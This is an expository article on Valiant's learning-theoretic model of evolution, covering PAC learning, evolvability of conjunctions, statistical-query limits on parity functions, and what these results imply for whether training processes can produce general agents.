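# Learning-theoretic models of evolution and which training processes could produce general agents

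## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Learning-theoretic models of evolution treat natural selection as a learning algorithm. Computer scientists use them to work out which behaviours selection could produce with a feasible number of organisms and generations. The Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant started the field in 2006 with a first version of his paper *Evolvability* (2009). The field bears on two opposing arguments about artificial intelligence. One is that evolution produced general intelligence, so a training process can too. The other is that learning human-level behaviour from data is provably intractable, meaning it would take an infeasible amount of computing, so no training process can do it.

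Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute the first argument to the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others. Chalmers's version relies mainly on the claim that if evolution can produce human intelligence by mechanical means, then human engineers probably can too, and before long. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make the second argument in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, presenting a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The two arguments conflict because evolution also had limited resources. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that someone who believes both that a physical process produced human beings and that no such process could feasibly do so must either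 give up a standard assumption of computer science or suppose that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

The question has two parts, capabilities and goals, because two systems with different goals can behave the same way in every situation they encounter in training. A theorem could therefore show that some process produces a general agent (roughly, a system that can pursue many different goals in many different environments) without showing which goals that agent would have or whether it would keep them.

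### The parts of a learning theorem

The theorems in this dispute belong to computational learning theory, a field that grew out of Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, and then asked which programs a machine could learn in a reasonable number of steps.

A result in this field starts from a class of target functions, which is a set of possible rules that includes the true one. The learner knows the set but not which rule is true. The setup also includes a source of examples and a limit on resources, usually on the number of examples and computing steps. The result is either a guarantee that some method succeeds within the limit, whichever rule is true, or a proof that no method does.

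Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates the set-up with a small child and a picture book. The inputs are pictures, described by yes-or-no attributes such as fur, four legs and hooves. The target function sorts the pictures into dogs and everything else, and the examples come from an adult who names what is on the page. Whether a class can be learned may depend on any of these choices. For instance, Valiant's 1984 paper also considers a learner that can choose inputs and ask an "oracle", perhaps a human expert, about them instead of waiting for whatever examples turn up. That learner may be able to learn classes that a more passive learner cannot.

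### Polynomial and exponential cost

Let n be the size of the problem, for example the number of attributes in each picture. A process is "feasible" here if the resources it needs are polynomial in n, meaning they stay below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Resources that grow like 2ⁿ are exponential. For n = 50, n² is 2,500, while 2ⁿ is a little over a quadrillion.

Suppose each step is one generation of a microbe that reproduces once a day. Then 2,500 generations take about seven years, and 2⁵⁰ generations take about three trillion years, nearly 700 times the age of the Earth. Going from n = 50 to n = 100 raises the first figure to 10,000 generations and multiplies the second by about a quadrillion. Faster reproduction helps little against exponential growth, since a microbe that reproduced twice as fast could only handle n = 51 in the time that n = 50 took before.

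Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the distinction to answer the creationist comparison of evolution to a tornado assembling an aeroplane in a junkyard. A tornado could in principle do it, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Blind search through possible organisms has the same problem, so Valiant asks how far selection improves on it, and in particular which mechanisms can evolve with polynomial resources.

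The line between polynomial and exponential running time is a rough guide to efficiency. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps does not, although the second is much faster at any realistic input size. Aaronson accepts this objection but defends the convention because polynomial methods have usually turned out to be usable in practice and exponential ones unusable. The convention is also technically convenient, because a polynomial method that calls another polynomial method is still polynomial.

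A more serious limitation for drawing conclusions about brains or particular AI systems is that these theorems describe how the required resources grow with n, but usually not the amount required at a fixed size. Aaronson judged that the theory of evolvability was nowhere near letting us calculate, from first principles, whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

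### PAC learning

The standard definition of successful learning descends from Valiant's 1984 paper and goes by the name of probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives a compact version. A class C is efficiently PAC-learnable if there is a single algorithm that does the following for every target function f in C, for every probability distribution over the inputs, and for every pair of numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1. It takes a random sample of labelled examples, runs in polynomial time, and with probability at least 1 − δ outputs a hypothesis h such that

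Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The size of the sample must itself be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the inputs and the size of the target function.

The "approximately" is ε, which allows the hypothesis to be wrong on a small fraction of inputs, because a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out every rare exception. The "probably" is δ, which allows for the occasional random sample that is so unrepresentative that no method could do well with it. Both ε and δ can be as small as one likes, but smaller values require more examples.

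PAC learning also requires the algorithm to succeed however often each input occurs, and results that meet this requirement are called distribution-independent. But the algorithm is tested on inputs that occur with the same frequencies as in training. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. PAC learning doesn't guarantee that the animal will choose well there.

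Conjunctions are a simple class that illustrates the definition. A conjunction is a rule that joins conditions with "and", such as "has fur and has four legs and does not have hooves". To learn an unknown conjunction over n attributes, the learner starts with a hypothesis that contains all 2n possible conditions (the presence and the absence of each attribute), then removes every condition that a positive example violates. With n = 50, and ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound Servedio states is about 6,000 examples, although there are more than a quadrillion possible inputs.

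The bound behind that figure is

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidate rules and m is a number of examples that suffices, provided the learner can find a candidate that fits them all. Since only the logarithm of |H| enters, quite modest amounts of data are enough even for extremely rich classes. The difficulty is in the proviso. Going through the candidates one by one takes exponential time in a rich class, and often nobody knows a much better way. Data can be plentiful, in other words, and learning still infeasible for want of computing time.

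Proofs that no feasible method exists generally rely on an unproven assumption. The best known is P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Many of the strongest results in learning theory need the stronger assumption that certain codes are hard to break. It can be easier to prove a limit on one restricted method. As Aaronson notes, someone might show that natural selection needs exponential time to produce some function without showing that every algorithm does.

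### What "not learnable" means

A class of functions is learnable when one feasible method works for every function in it. If a class is not learnable, every feasible method fails on at least one function in the class, under at least one distribution of inputs, but that function may differ from method to method. So proving that a class is not learnable does not by itself show that any particular function in it cannot be learned.

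Valiant used ciphers in 1984 as evidence that some easily computed functions are not learnable. Each secret key k gives a function E_k that turns messages into coded text. If the cipher is secure, no feasible method can use examples of messages and their encodings to find a program that encodes new messages as E_k does, so the class of these functions, one for each key, is not learnable. Yet each E_k is quick to compute, and a machine with the right key built in can encode messages without any examples.

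The case also separates two easily confused claims, that a task takes too long to perform and that a program for it is too hard to find from data. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models partly by this distinction, and finds that surprisingly many amount to the claim that the program is too hard to find.

The same thing happens with neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions on which most current AI systems run. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, observe that anyone who already knows the target function can set up the network to compute it before training begins, which makes it pointless to ask whether the network can "learn" it. They instead ask whether a network can learn a given function from a random starting point, and whether it can learn an unknown member of a class of functions from a starting point chosen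 without knowing which member it is.

A shortage of examples produces the same pattern as a shortage of computing time. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a No-Free-Lunch theorem. For any learner that is given fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a task on which it has at least a 1/7 chance of getting at least 1/8 of cases wrong, even though another learner would succeed. The successful learner can be trivial, such as one whose only candidate is the correct function. They conclude that learning needs some prior knowledge. Whatever makes a system favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is usually called its inductive bias.

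These grounds don't justify dismissing every class-wide result, though. Somebody, or some earlier process, must find the answer before it can be built in. Failure on a class also sometimes carries over to its individual members, as it does with parity functions, which output one value if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are on, and the other value if not. Abbe and Sandon point out that a network's random starting weights are no more likely to favour one input bit than another. Renumbering the bits turns any hidden subset into any other of the same size, so the network is equally likely to learn the parity function for each of them. If no starting point makes the class learnable by a given training method, that method also can't learn a typical single parity function from a random start.

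Much depends on whether such a link connects human-level behaviour to the hard members of a class, or whether the starting point (a genome, a network's design or the results of earlier training) already favours that behaviour.

### How engineers train AI systems

*What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, describes the usual machine learning recipe as setting a clear goal for a system and teaching it to improve on that goal with ever-larger datasets. Training a neural network changes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large network has billions of them.

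Gradient descent is the standard way of changing them. A formula measures the network's error on the training data, and calculus gives, for every parameter at once, the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. The algorithm then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

new value = old value − step size × slope.

It repeats this many times. Nobody has to know in advance what the finished parameters should be, only how to measure the error.

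To compute the exact slope, the algorithm would have to go through all the data before every step. In practice, engineers estimate it from a small random sample, a mini-batch of perhaps a few hundred examples, and draw a new one for each step. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimates are noisy but take little computation. A batch can be as small as one example or as large as the whole dataset, in which case the method is plain gradient descent.

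Large language models first go through pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The less probability it gave to the token that follows, the larger the error. Since the text contains the answers, nobody needs to label it, so developers can use a large part of what people have put online.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The system acts, for example by writing a program or answering a question, and an automatic test, a human judge or another model gives it a score called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. No one shows the system the right action, so it can learn only from the actions it happens to try.

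## Valiant's model of evolution as learning

In Valiant's model, natural selection is guided only by one score for each variant of an organism, the sum of how well that variant did over many experiences. Natural selection has no labelled answers to learn from and no gradients to follow.

### Conditions, responses and performance

Valiant's model describes how a way of responding to circumstances evolves. Variables x₁ to xₙ describe the circumstances, and each is either on (+1) or off (−1), so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. In his main example, each variable represents whether a cell is producing a certain protein, and the response is whether the cell produces one further protein.

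The ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to every condition. The organism's genome encodes a hypothesis r, which gives its actual response. A probability distribution D says how often each condition occurs. The performance of r is then

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ conditions x. The product f(x)r(x) is +1 when the organism responds as it should and −1 when it doesn't, so each experience brings a benefit or a penalty of the same size, and performance is the average. It equals 1 minus twice the fraction of wrong responses. A perfect hypothesis scores 1, coin-tossing scores 0 and a hypothesis that is always wrong scores −1.

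### One generation

Each generation starts from a single hypothesis r. Mutation produces a set of variants called the neighbourhood of r, which includes r itself. The neighbourhood can only be polynomially large in n and 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from perfect performance, because a limited population can't contain unlimited variants. Each variant must also have a probability of at least one over a polynomial, so that enough organisms carry it to reveal how well it performs.

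Each variant r′ then has s experiences drawn from D, and its average score over them is its empirical performance, v(r′). The experiences can belong to many organisms or to a few with many experiences each, but s must also be polynomial.

Because v(r′) is only an estimate, a tiny difference between two variants may be luck. The model therefore has a tolerance t, which sorts the variants into three groups:

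- beneficial, if v(r′) ≥ v(r) + t;
- neutral, if v(r′) is less than t above v(r) and no more than t below it;
- harmful, if v(r′) < v(r) − t.

If there are beneficial variants, the next generation's hypothesis is drawn at random from them, with each variant's chance proportional to how often mutation produces it. If there are none, it is drawn the same way from the neutral variants, which always include the current hypothesis r. Harmful variants die out. The tolerance must be at least one over a polynomial, because otherwise selection would act on differences too small to detect with any feasible sample.

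The surviving variant needn't be the best one available. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) reviews several changes to the model's rules that don't affect which classes can evolve, including always selecting a variant with the highest or nearly the highest score.

### The definition of "evolvable"

A class C of ideal functions is evolvable over a distribution D if there is a way of encoding hypotheses, a mutation scheme, and a set of polynomial limits on neighbourhood, sample and generations, such that the following holds. For every f in C, every ε > 0 and every starting hypothesis, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the hypothesis after g generations satisfies

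Perf(r) > 1 − ε,

where g is a polynomial in n and 1/ε. If one scheme achieves this for every D, the class is evolvable without qualification, or distribution-independently.

As in PAC learning, a single scheme has to work for every function in the class, because mutation does not depend on which f is the ideal function. Valiant also requires evolution to succeed from any starting point, so that it can follow one ideal function after another, with the end of one phase serving as the start of the next. If each phase had to begin from some special hypothesis, the organisms might have to survive an arbitrarily large drop in performance to get back to it. To avoid such drops, he also limits how widely the tolerance can vary, since a huge tolerance would let a disastrous mutation count as neutral.

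Valiant's definition allows any mutation procedure that a computer could carry out in polynomial time, including point mutations and the copying or deletion of stretches of DNA. A proof that a class is evolvable therefore shows that some such procedure would work, but whether real genomes have one like it is a biological question. A proof that a class is not evolvable is stronger in this respect, because it rules out every such procedure.

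### Selection depends only on totals

This model differs from ordinary learning in its feedback. Suppose the ideal function is "x₁ and x₄". The conjunction learner that Servedio describes receives individual labelled examples, so it can rule out x₂ after a single example in which x₂ is off and the right answer is yes.

In Valiant's model, each experience adds +1 or −1 to a total, and selection depends only on that total. Organisms with the hypotheses "x₁" and "x₄" make errors in different conditions, but both score 1/2, so selection does not distinguish between them.

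Valiant justifies this by arguing that the relationship between genes and the traits they produce may be extremely complicated, and that evolution works without any knowledge of it. An organism that fails in some condition leaves fewer descendants, but no mechanism identifies the part of its genome responsible and corrects it. He therefore sets aside Ros's earlier work on evolutionary algorithms for conjunctions, which allowed a step to depend on how many bits of the input differed from the hypothesis.

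Everything evolvable is PAC-learnable, because a PAC learner can simulate each generation by scoring the variants on its labelled examples. The reverse is false. Parity functions, the standard counterexample, are PAC-learnable but not evolvable.

### A worked example

Suppose f is "x₁ and x₄", so the best response is yes when both variables are on and no otherwise. Suppose all 2ⁿ conditions are equally frequent (the uniform distribution). The hypotheses are also conjunctions, and a mutation can add, drop, or replace one variable.

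A hypothesis with no variables always outputs yes, which is wrong in three quarters of conditions, so its performance is −1/2. The short route to the target starts by adding x₁. This leaves errors only where x₁ is on and x₄ is off, which is a quarter of conditions, so performance rises to 1/2. Adding x₄ then raises it to 1.

Evolution will often take a longer route, because adding wrong variables raises the score at first. The hypothesis "x₂" is unrelated to the target, but it outputs "no" half the time, and "no" is usually correct. It is wrong in half of all conditions and scores 0, well above the empty hypothesis's −1/2. With ten variables, all ten possible additions to the empty hypothesis are beneficial and equally likely, and eight of them are wrong.

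Suppose x₂ gets in. The next generation then has 20 variants to try:

| Mutation of "x₂" | Number of variants | Performance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x₁ or x₄ | 2 | 1/2 | Beneficial |
| Swap x₂ for x₁ or x₄ | 2 | 1/2 | Beneficial |
| Add another wrong variable | 7 | 1/4 | Beneficial |
| Swap x₂ for another wrong variable | 7 | 0 | Neutral |
| No change | 1 | 0 | Neutral |
| Drop x₂ | 1 | −1/2 | Harmful |

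With Valiant's mutation probabilities, the survivor contains x₁ or x₄ about two times in five, and otherwise it gains a second wrong variable. Suppose the survivor is "x₁ and x₂", which scores 1/2. Adding another wrong variable would not raise the score. The only improvements are to swap x₂ for x₄, which reaches the target directly, or to add x₄, which gives "x₁, x₂ and x₄" and a score of 3/4. The survivor then errs only when x₁ and x₄ are on and x₂ is off, and the only beneficial mutation left is to drop x₂.

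Diochnos and Turán, in *On Evolvability*, give a formula that produces all these scores. If a hypothesis contains m of the right variables and k wrong ones, and u right ones are still missing, then under the uniform distribution

Perf = 1 − 2^(1−m−u) − 2^(1−m−k) + 2^(2−m−k−u).

Adding a wrong variable therefore changes performance by 2^(−m−k) × (1 − 2^(1−u)). The change is positive while two or more right variables are missing, zero when one is missing and negative when none is. So x₂ raises performance at the start, has no effect in the middle and lowers performance at the end, although neither x₂ nor the target has changed.

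### The theorem on conjunctions and disjunctions

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions and disjunctions are evolvable over the uniform distribution. A disjunction joins its variables with "or". A monotone rule contains no negations, so it can require x₂ to be on but can't require it to be off.

The proof uses the mutations from the worked example, of which there are at most about n². It also sets a length q = ⌈log₂(dn/ε)⌉, where d is a constant. A conjunction of more than q variables is true so rarely that which variables it contains hardly affects performance. In the first case, the target and the starting hypothesis both have at most q variables, and evolution goes through two phases.

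1. The hypothesis collects the right variables. While any of them is missing, adding it or swapping it in for a wrong one is beneficial. Mutations that lose a right variable are harmful or at best neutral, so they never survive while a beneficial one is available. Wrong variables may come and go in the meantime. Each missing variable has a fair chance of entering in every generation, and the time until all have entered is an instance of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set. For m right variables the answer is of order n(ln m + ln(2/ε)).
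2. The hypothesis sheds the wrong variables. Once all the right ones are in, the only beneficial mutations are those that drop a wrong one. This takes a number of generations of order n.

If the starting hypothesis has more than q variables, it first loses variables one at a time. Each loss changes so few responses that it counts as neutral, and random drift shortens the hypothesis until the main phases can begin. If the target has more than q variables, the right answer is almost always no, and any hypothesis that has grown to about q variables is close enough. The result for disjunctions follows by symmetry, since swapping "and" and "or" and negating the inputs gives the negation of the original rule.

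The prologue depends on neutral mutations, and they seem to matter in practice as well. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated a version of the model in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*. One of their targets was the majority function, which is true when at least half the variables are on. With neutral mutations allowed, 60% of runs succeeded at 50 variables. Without them, every run failed with 20 or more variables.

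The theorem's two conditions, monotone rules and uniform inputs, both matter. If negations are allowed, a starting hypothesis may contain the negations of several variables in the target. It is then false on nearly every input, so it scores well when the target is long, and no single mutation improves it. Kanade and colleagues describe a method by Jacobson that solves this problem for the uniform distribution by adding mutations that negate several parts of a hypothesis at once. With these mutations, general conjunctions evolve too.

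Uneven inputs are a bigger obstacle. In an example by Diochnos and Turán, the target is "x₁ and x₂", each of these variables is on a third of the time, and every other variable is on a tenth of the time. Starting from the empty hypothesis, evolution tends to add wrong variables until it has 42. The resulting hypothesis almost always outputs no, which is correct in eight ninths of conditions and scores about 7/9. Replacing a wrong variable with x₁ then lowers the score very slightly, because x₁ is on more often and so the hypothesis outputs yes more often, mostly when the correct answer is no. With more than 840 variables, the process gets stuck in this way at least nine times in ten.

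In that example one mutation scheme fails, but another might have worked. Feldman (2011) showed in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* that no single scheme lets conjunctions evolve under every distribution if the feedback only counts right and wrong responses. Valiant had left this question open. PAC learners, which see individual examples, can learn conjunctions under every distribution, so losing those examples limits learning even for very simple rules.

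### What the theorem costs

In Valiant's proof, evolution needs only on the order of n log(n/ε) generations. For a two-variable target with n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the coupon collector's formula gives about 37 generations for the first phase, up to a constant factor.

Each variant needs a sample of order (n/ε)⁶ experiences, which for n = 10 and ε = 0.1 is 100⁶, or a trillion. The constants in the proof make the sample larger. With d = 1, q is 7, the tolerance t is 2⁻¹⁵, and the sample, which Valiant sets at 1/t³, is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. A million organisms with a million relevant experiences each would supply only a trillion experiences.

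Yet with ten variables there are only 1,024 possible conditions and 1,024 monotone conjunctions. The sample is so large because the proof covers the worst case, in which improvements may be as small as 2⁻²ᑫ, or one part in 16,384 here. The proof also uses more experiences than strictly necessary to make misjudgements exponentially rare. In the worked example, the differences that matter are all 1/4 or more, and a thousand experiences would usually reveal them. The trillion is therefore an upper limit from one proof, not an estimate of what evolution needs.

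Better arguments lower the required sample size. Diochnos and Turán analyse nearly the same procedure and find that a sample of order (1/ε)⁴, times some logarithms, is enough, with the number of variables entering only through a logarithm. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is tens of millions of experiences per variant under standard statistical bounds. Diochnos and Turán also show that a hypothesis that starts with five variables or fewer would need at most ten generations, unless the samples are unrepresentative.

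Fidalgo and Ye simulated evolution with only 1,000 experiences per generation, and monotone conjunctions reached a performance of 0.95 in little more than one generation on average, at every size from 5 to 50 variables. This is weaker support than it appears, because they drew their targets at random, and random conjunctions over many variables tend to be long. A conjunction of 20 variables is true in only about one in a million conditions, so almost any long starting hypothesis scores above 0.95 before any evolution.

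### What the model leaves out

Earlier mathematical theories of evolution, in the tradition of Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, analysed how populations change and tried to predict which would win in competition. Valiant asked which mechanisms are simple enough to evolve with the time and organisms available. He judged that discussions of competition and survival had not answered this quantitatively. He made the question precise by fixing a target. He asked which ideal functions produce fitness landscapes (maps from genomes to performance) that selection can climb, rather than speculating about which landscapes occur in nature.

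The model greatly simplifies biology. Only one genotype survives each generation, whereas real populations are varied. Valiant thinks this is enough for studying which functions can evolve, and suggests a way to represent variation. One can treat the surviving genotype as the genome of a whole population, with its members' genomes joined end to end. The first member determines the behaviour, and the others are a reserve that later mutations can draw on. Operations that splice members together would then represent recombination.

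Organisms in the model also don't affect one another. Performance depends on f and D alone, but a predator's best response depends on what its prey does, and the prey is evolving as well. The model can represent this only as an external change in f or D. It also counts every experience equally, so a missed meal lowers performance as much as a fatal mistake, although Valiant mentions in his 2006 report that each condition could have its own weight.

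The fixed target is the least troublesome of these simplifications. Kanade and colleagues proved that any class evolvable over some distribution remains evolvable over it when the ideal function drifts, provided that the drift per generation is below one over a certain polynomial. In any given generation after the initial improvement, performance is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

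The permitted drift can be very slow. For rules that output yes when a weighted sum of ten inputs is at least zero, with inputs spread evenly in all directions and ε = 0.1, the best response can change in only about 4 of every 100,000 conditions per generation. The ideal function could still turn into its exact opposite in about 25,000 generations while the organisms keep up. Short conjunctions can't change so gradually, because replacing x₄ with x₅ in "x₁ and x₄" alters the best response in a quarter of all conditions. A jump like that is better described as a new target, and evolution has to start improving performance again from the organisms' current function.

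Valiant's theory predicts that organisms don't contain the kinds of structures it classes as unable to evolve. He said in 2006 that finding such structures would challenge the whole approach.

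## What evolution cannot learn efficiently

A proof that a class of functions cannot evolve must rule out every mutation scheme and every way of encoding hypotheses. There are too many to check one by one, so computer scientists measure how much selection can reveal about the ideal function, whatever the genome looks like. They use a model that Michael Kearns designed to study learning from data with wrong labels.

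### Statistical queries

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, took away the learner's individual examples and replaced them with an oracle that answers questions about averages. In the notation that later papers use, a statistical query (SQ) consists of a function ψ(x, y) of an input x and its label y, with values between −1 and +1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle may return any number v such that

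|v − E[ψ(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ,

where f is the target and E is the average over the distribution D. A class is SQ-learnable if some algorithm can reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time, with τ never smaller than one over a polynomial. There is no δ in this definition, because the oracle always answers within the tolerance and so the learner can't get an unlucky sample.

For example, a learner looking for an unknown conjunction can ask what fraction of all inputs have x₂ off and yes as the right answer. If the target is "x₁ and x₄" and inputs are uniform, the fraction is one in eight, so x₂ can't be part of the rule. For x₁, the fraction is zero. The learner asks about each variable in turn and keeps those with answers close to zero.

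Anyone with labelled data can answer such queries by averaging over on the order of 1/τ² examples, so every SQ-learnable class is PAC-learnable. These averages can also be estimated from noisy data, and Kearns proved that an SQ-learnable class remains learnable when random errors flip each label with any fixed probability below one half.

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) is more restricted. The learner chooses a function φ(x) of the input alone, and the oracle returns a number v such that

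|v − E[φ(x) f(x)]| ≤ τ.

The learner can therefore find out only how well functions of its choice correlate with the target.

### Evolution as a series of queries

Performance in Valiant's model is E[f(x) r(x)], which is exactly what a correlational query estimates. A CSQ learner can therefore imitate evolution one generation at a time:

1. It runs the mutation procedure on the current hypothesis r to list the variants. This takes no knowledge of f.
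2. It makes one query for each variant r′, with φ = r′, and gets the variant's performance to within τ.
3. It simulates the variant's s experiences by tossing a biased coin s times. Each experience is worth +1 with probability (1 + Perf(r′))/2 and −1 otherwise, so the average of the tosses stands in for the empirical performance.
4. It sorts the variants into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and draws the survivor by Valiant's rule.

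An error of τ in the performance shifts each coin's bias by at most τ/2. If the whole simulation takes 200,000 tosses, a tolerance of one in ten million changes its outcome with probability at most 1%. In general, τ must be small compared with one over the total number of experiences, which is polynomial. The number of queries is also polynomial, because it equals the number of variants tested. So every evolvable class is CSQ-learnable, and therefore SQ-learnable. Valiant used a similar simulation to prove that evolvable classes are SQ-learnable.

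Feldman proved the converse in 2008, that every CSQ-learnable class is evolvable. In Reyzin's outline, the proof first replaces each query with yes-or-no questions about whether the correlation between φ and f is above some threshold. A few such questions narrow down the correlation, as in binary search.

A suitable mutation scheme can get the answers from selection. The genome stores the answers so far, and at each question it has two main mutations. One records a "yes" and mixes a small amount of φ into the organism's behaviour, while the other records a "no" and leaves the behaviour unchanged. If φ correlates strongly enough with f, the "yes" mutation improves performance by more than the tolerance, so it is beneficial and survives. If not, neither mutation is beneficial, and the "no" mutation nearly always survives because the scheme makes it much more common. Once the genome has all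 the answers, it switches to the behaviour the learning algorithm would have output.

No one suggests that organisms work like this. The construction needs a genome that contains a whole learning algorithm and can clear its memory, because evolution must succeed from any starting point. In 2011 Feldman remarked that all earlier proofs of equivalence exploited a "somewhat unnatural" feature of Valiant's rule, which counts small losses of performance as neutral. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan had already shown in 2010 that the total loss can be kept below any non-negligible amount fixed in advance. The converse is therefore poor evidence that any particular class evolves in nature, but it is useful for finding evolution's limits. Some mutation scheme can evolve any class that correlational queries can learn, so a search for the classes that such queries cannot learn will cover every class that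 evolution cannot learn.

### Why parity functions cannot evolve

A parity function outputs +1 if an odd number of the variables in a given subset are true, and −1 if an even number are. There are 2ⁿ parity functions over n variables, one for each subset. Valiant used a theorem of Kearns's to show that this class is not evolvable, even over the uniform distribution. The proof is short for correlational queries.

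Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated when all 2ⁿ conditions are equally likely. The functions depend on different subsets of the variables, so at least one variable belongs to only one subset. Flipping that variable changes the output of one function but not the other. If each condition is paired with the one that differs only in that variable, the two functions agree on one member of each pair and disagree on the other. They therefore agree exactly half the time, and their correlation is zero.

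It follows that no hypothesis can correlate noticeably with many parity functions. Let h be any hypothesis, and let c_S be its correlation with f_S, the parity function of S. The average of a square can't be negative, so

E[(h − Σ c_S f_S)²] ≥ 0.

When one multiplies this out, all the products of two different parity functions average to zero. What remains is E[h²] − Σ c_S², and E[h²] is at most 1 because h lies between −1 and +1. Therefore

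Σ c_S² ≤ 1.

This is Pythagoras's theorem with 2ⁿ perpendicular directions instead of two or three. If h has a correlation of at least τ in absolute value with each of k parity functions, then kτ² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/τ².

With n = 50 variables and a tolerance of τ = 0.01, a hypothesis can correlate detectably with at most 10,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ parity functions. Zero is an acceptable answer to the query for all the others, so testing one variant rules out at most 10,000 candidates. A population that tests a thousand variants in each of a million generations rules out at most 10¹³, less than 1% of the total. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and even a trillion tests would eliminate at most about one in a hundred trillion.

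More precise tests don't help much. Halving τ lets each test rule out four times as many candidates, but measuring performance that precisely takes about four times as many experiences. Evolution needs roughly 2ⁿ experiences in total, however it divides them among tests. A compromise between the remaining candidates wouldn't work either, because any two of them disagree on half of all conditions, so no hypothesis is close to both.

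Parity functions differ most clearly from conjunctions when the hypotheses are also parity functions. When the target was "x₁ and x₄", a hypothesis with only x₁ already scored 1/2. When the target is a parity function of 25 variables, a hypothesis with 24 of the right variables scores exactly 0, the same as one with none of them. Selection therefore cannot favor partly correct hypotheses, and some mutation has to produce the whole subset by chance.

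Kearns's theorem is broader because it covers all statistical queries, not just correlational ones. He fixed a query, chose the parity function at random and calculated how much the correct answer varies. The variance is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For n = 50, the standard deviation is at most about 15 parts in a billion, far below any feasible tolerance. The proof uses no unproven assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

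The theorem applies to the class of all parity functions, but parity functions of just two variables can evolve under uniform inputs. For example, 50 variables form only 1,225 pairs, so mutation can generate them all. The theorem also assumes that selection rewards only the final response, and rewarding intermediate steps can make long parity functions learnable.

### Is parity a fair test?

It is hard to think of an organism that would benefit from knowing whether an odd number of 25 proteins are present. Valiant anticipated the complaint that such parity functions are biologically unnatural, and replied that this is "exactly the prediction of our theory", because evolution can't rely on them. The reply is consistent, but their absence from biology supports the theory only weakly, because organisms might simply have no use for them.

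A better reason to take the result seriously is that some classes that look more natural contain parity functions. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one variable. A tree with 7 questions can compute the parity of 3 variables, and a tree with 1,023 can compute the parity of 10. With 1,024 variables to choose from, trees of this size can compute about 3 × 10²³ different parity functions, all uncorrelated with one another. Reyzin explains that this is why statistical query algorithms can't efficiently learn decision trees. The same applies to conjunctions joined by "or" and to finite automata, which are simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time. So none of these classes is evolvable over the uniform distribution. But the argument relies on the members that encode parity functions, and doesn't show how many of the decision trees an organism might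 need are equally hard.

### Finding the subset from examples

A PAC learner can find the hidden subset easily by linear algebra. Write each variable as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Let aᵢ be 1 if variable i is in the hidden subset and 0 if it isn't. A labelled example then gives an equation for the unknown a's,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = y (mod 2),

where y is 1 for odd and 0 for even, and "mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters.

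Suppose there are three variables and the hidden subset is x₁ and x₃. In one example, only x₂ is on and the label is "even", so a₂ = 0. In another, x₁ and x₂ are on and the label is "odd", so a₁ + a₂ is odd and a₁ must be 1. In a third, all three are on and the label is "even", so a₃ must be 1, and the learner has identified the whole subset.

Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one unknown at a time, takes about n³ steps for n variables. A set of n + 10 random examples determines the subset with a probability above 99.9%. For 50 variables, that means 60 examples and roughly 125,000 steps.

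This method uses each label exactly, so a single wrong label can spoil the answer. Reyzin reports that the best algorithm for parity with randomly flipped labels, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. In 2020 researchers widely believed that no efficient algorithm existed. Kearns found that statistical queries, which give a learner averages instead of individual examples, could learn practically every class then known to be PAC-learnable except parity. Evolution is more restricted than a statistical query learner because it gets only correlations.

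### What correlations leave out

Whether that further restriction matters depends on whether the distribution of conditions is fixed in advance. A result of Bshouty and Feldman's from 2002, which Reyzin reproduces, splits any statistical query into four parts:

E[ψ(x, f(x))] = ½E[ψ(x, +1) f(x)] − ½E[ψ(x, −1) f(x)] + ½E[ψ(x, +1)] + ½E[ψ(x, −1)].

The first two terms are correlations with the target. The last two depend only on the distribution of inputs, so a learner that knows this distribution can compute them itself. SQ and CSQ learning are therefore equivalent when the distribution is fixed and known.

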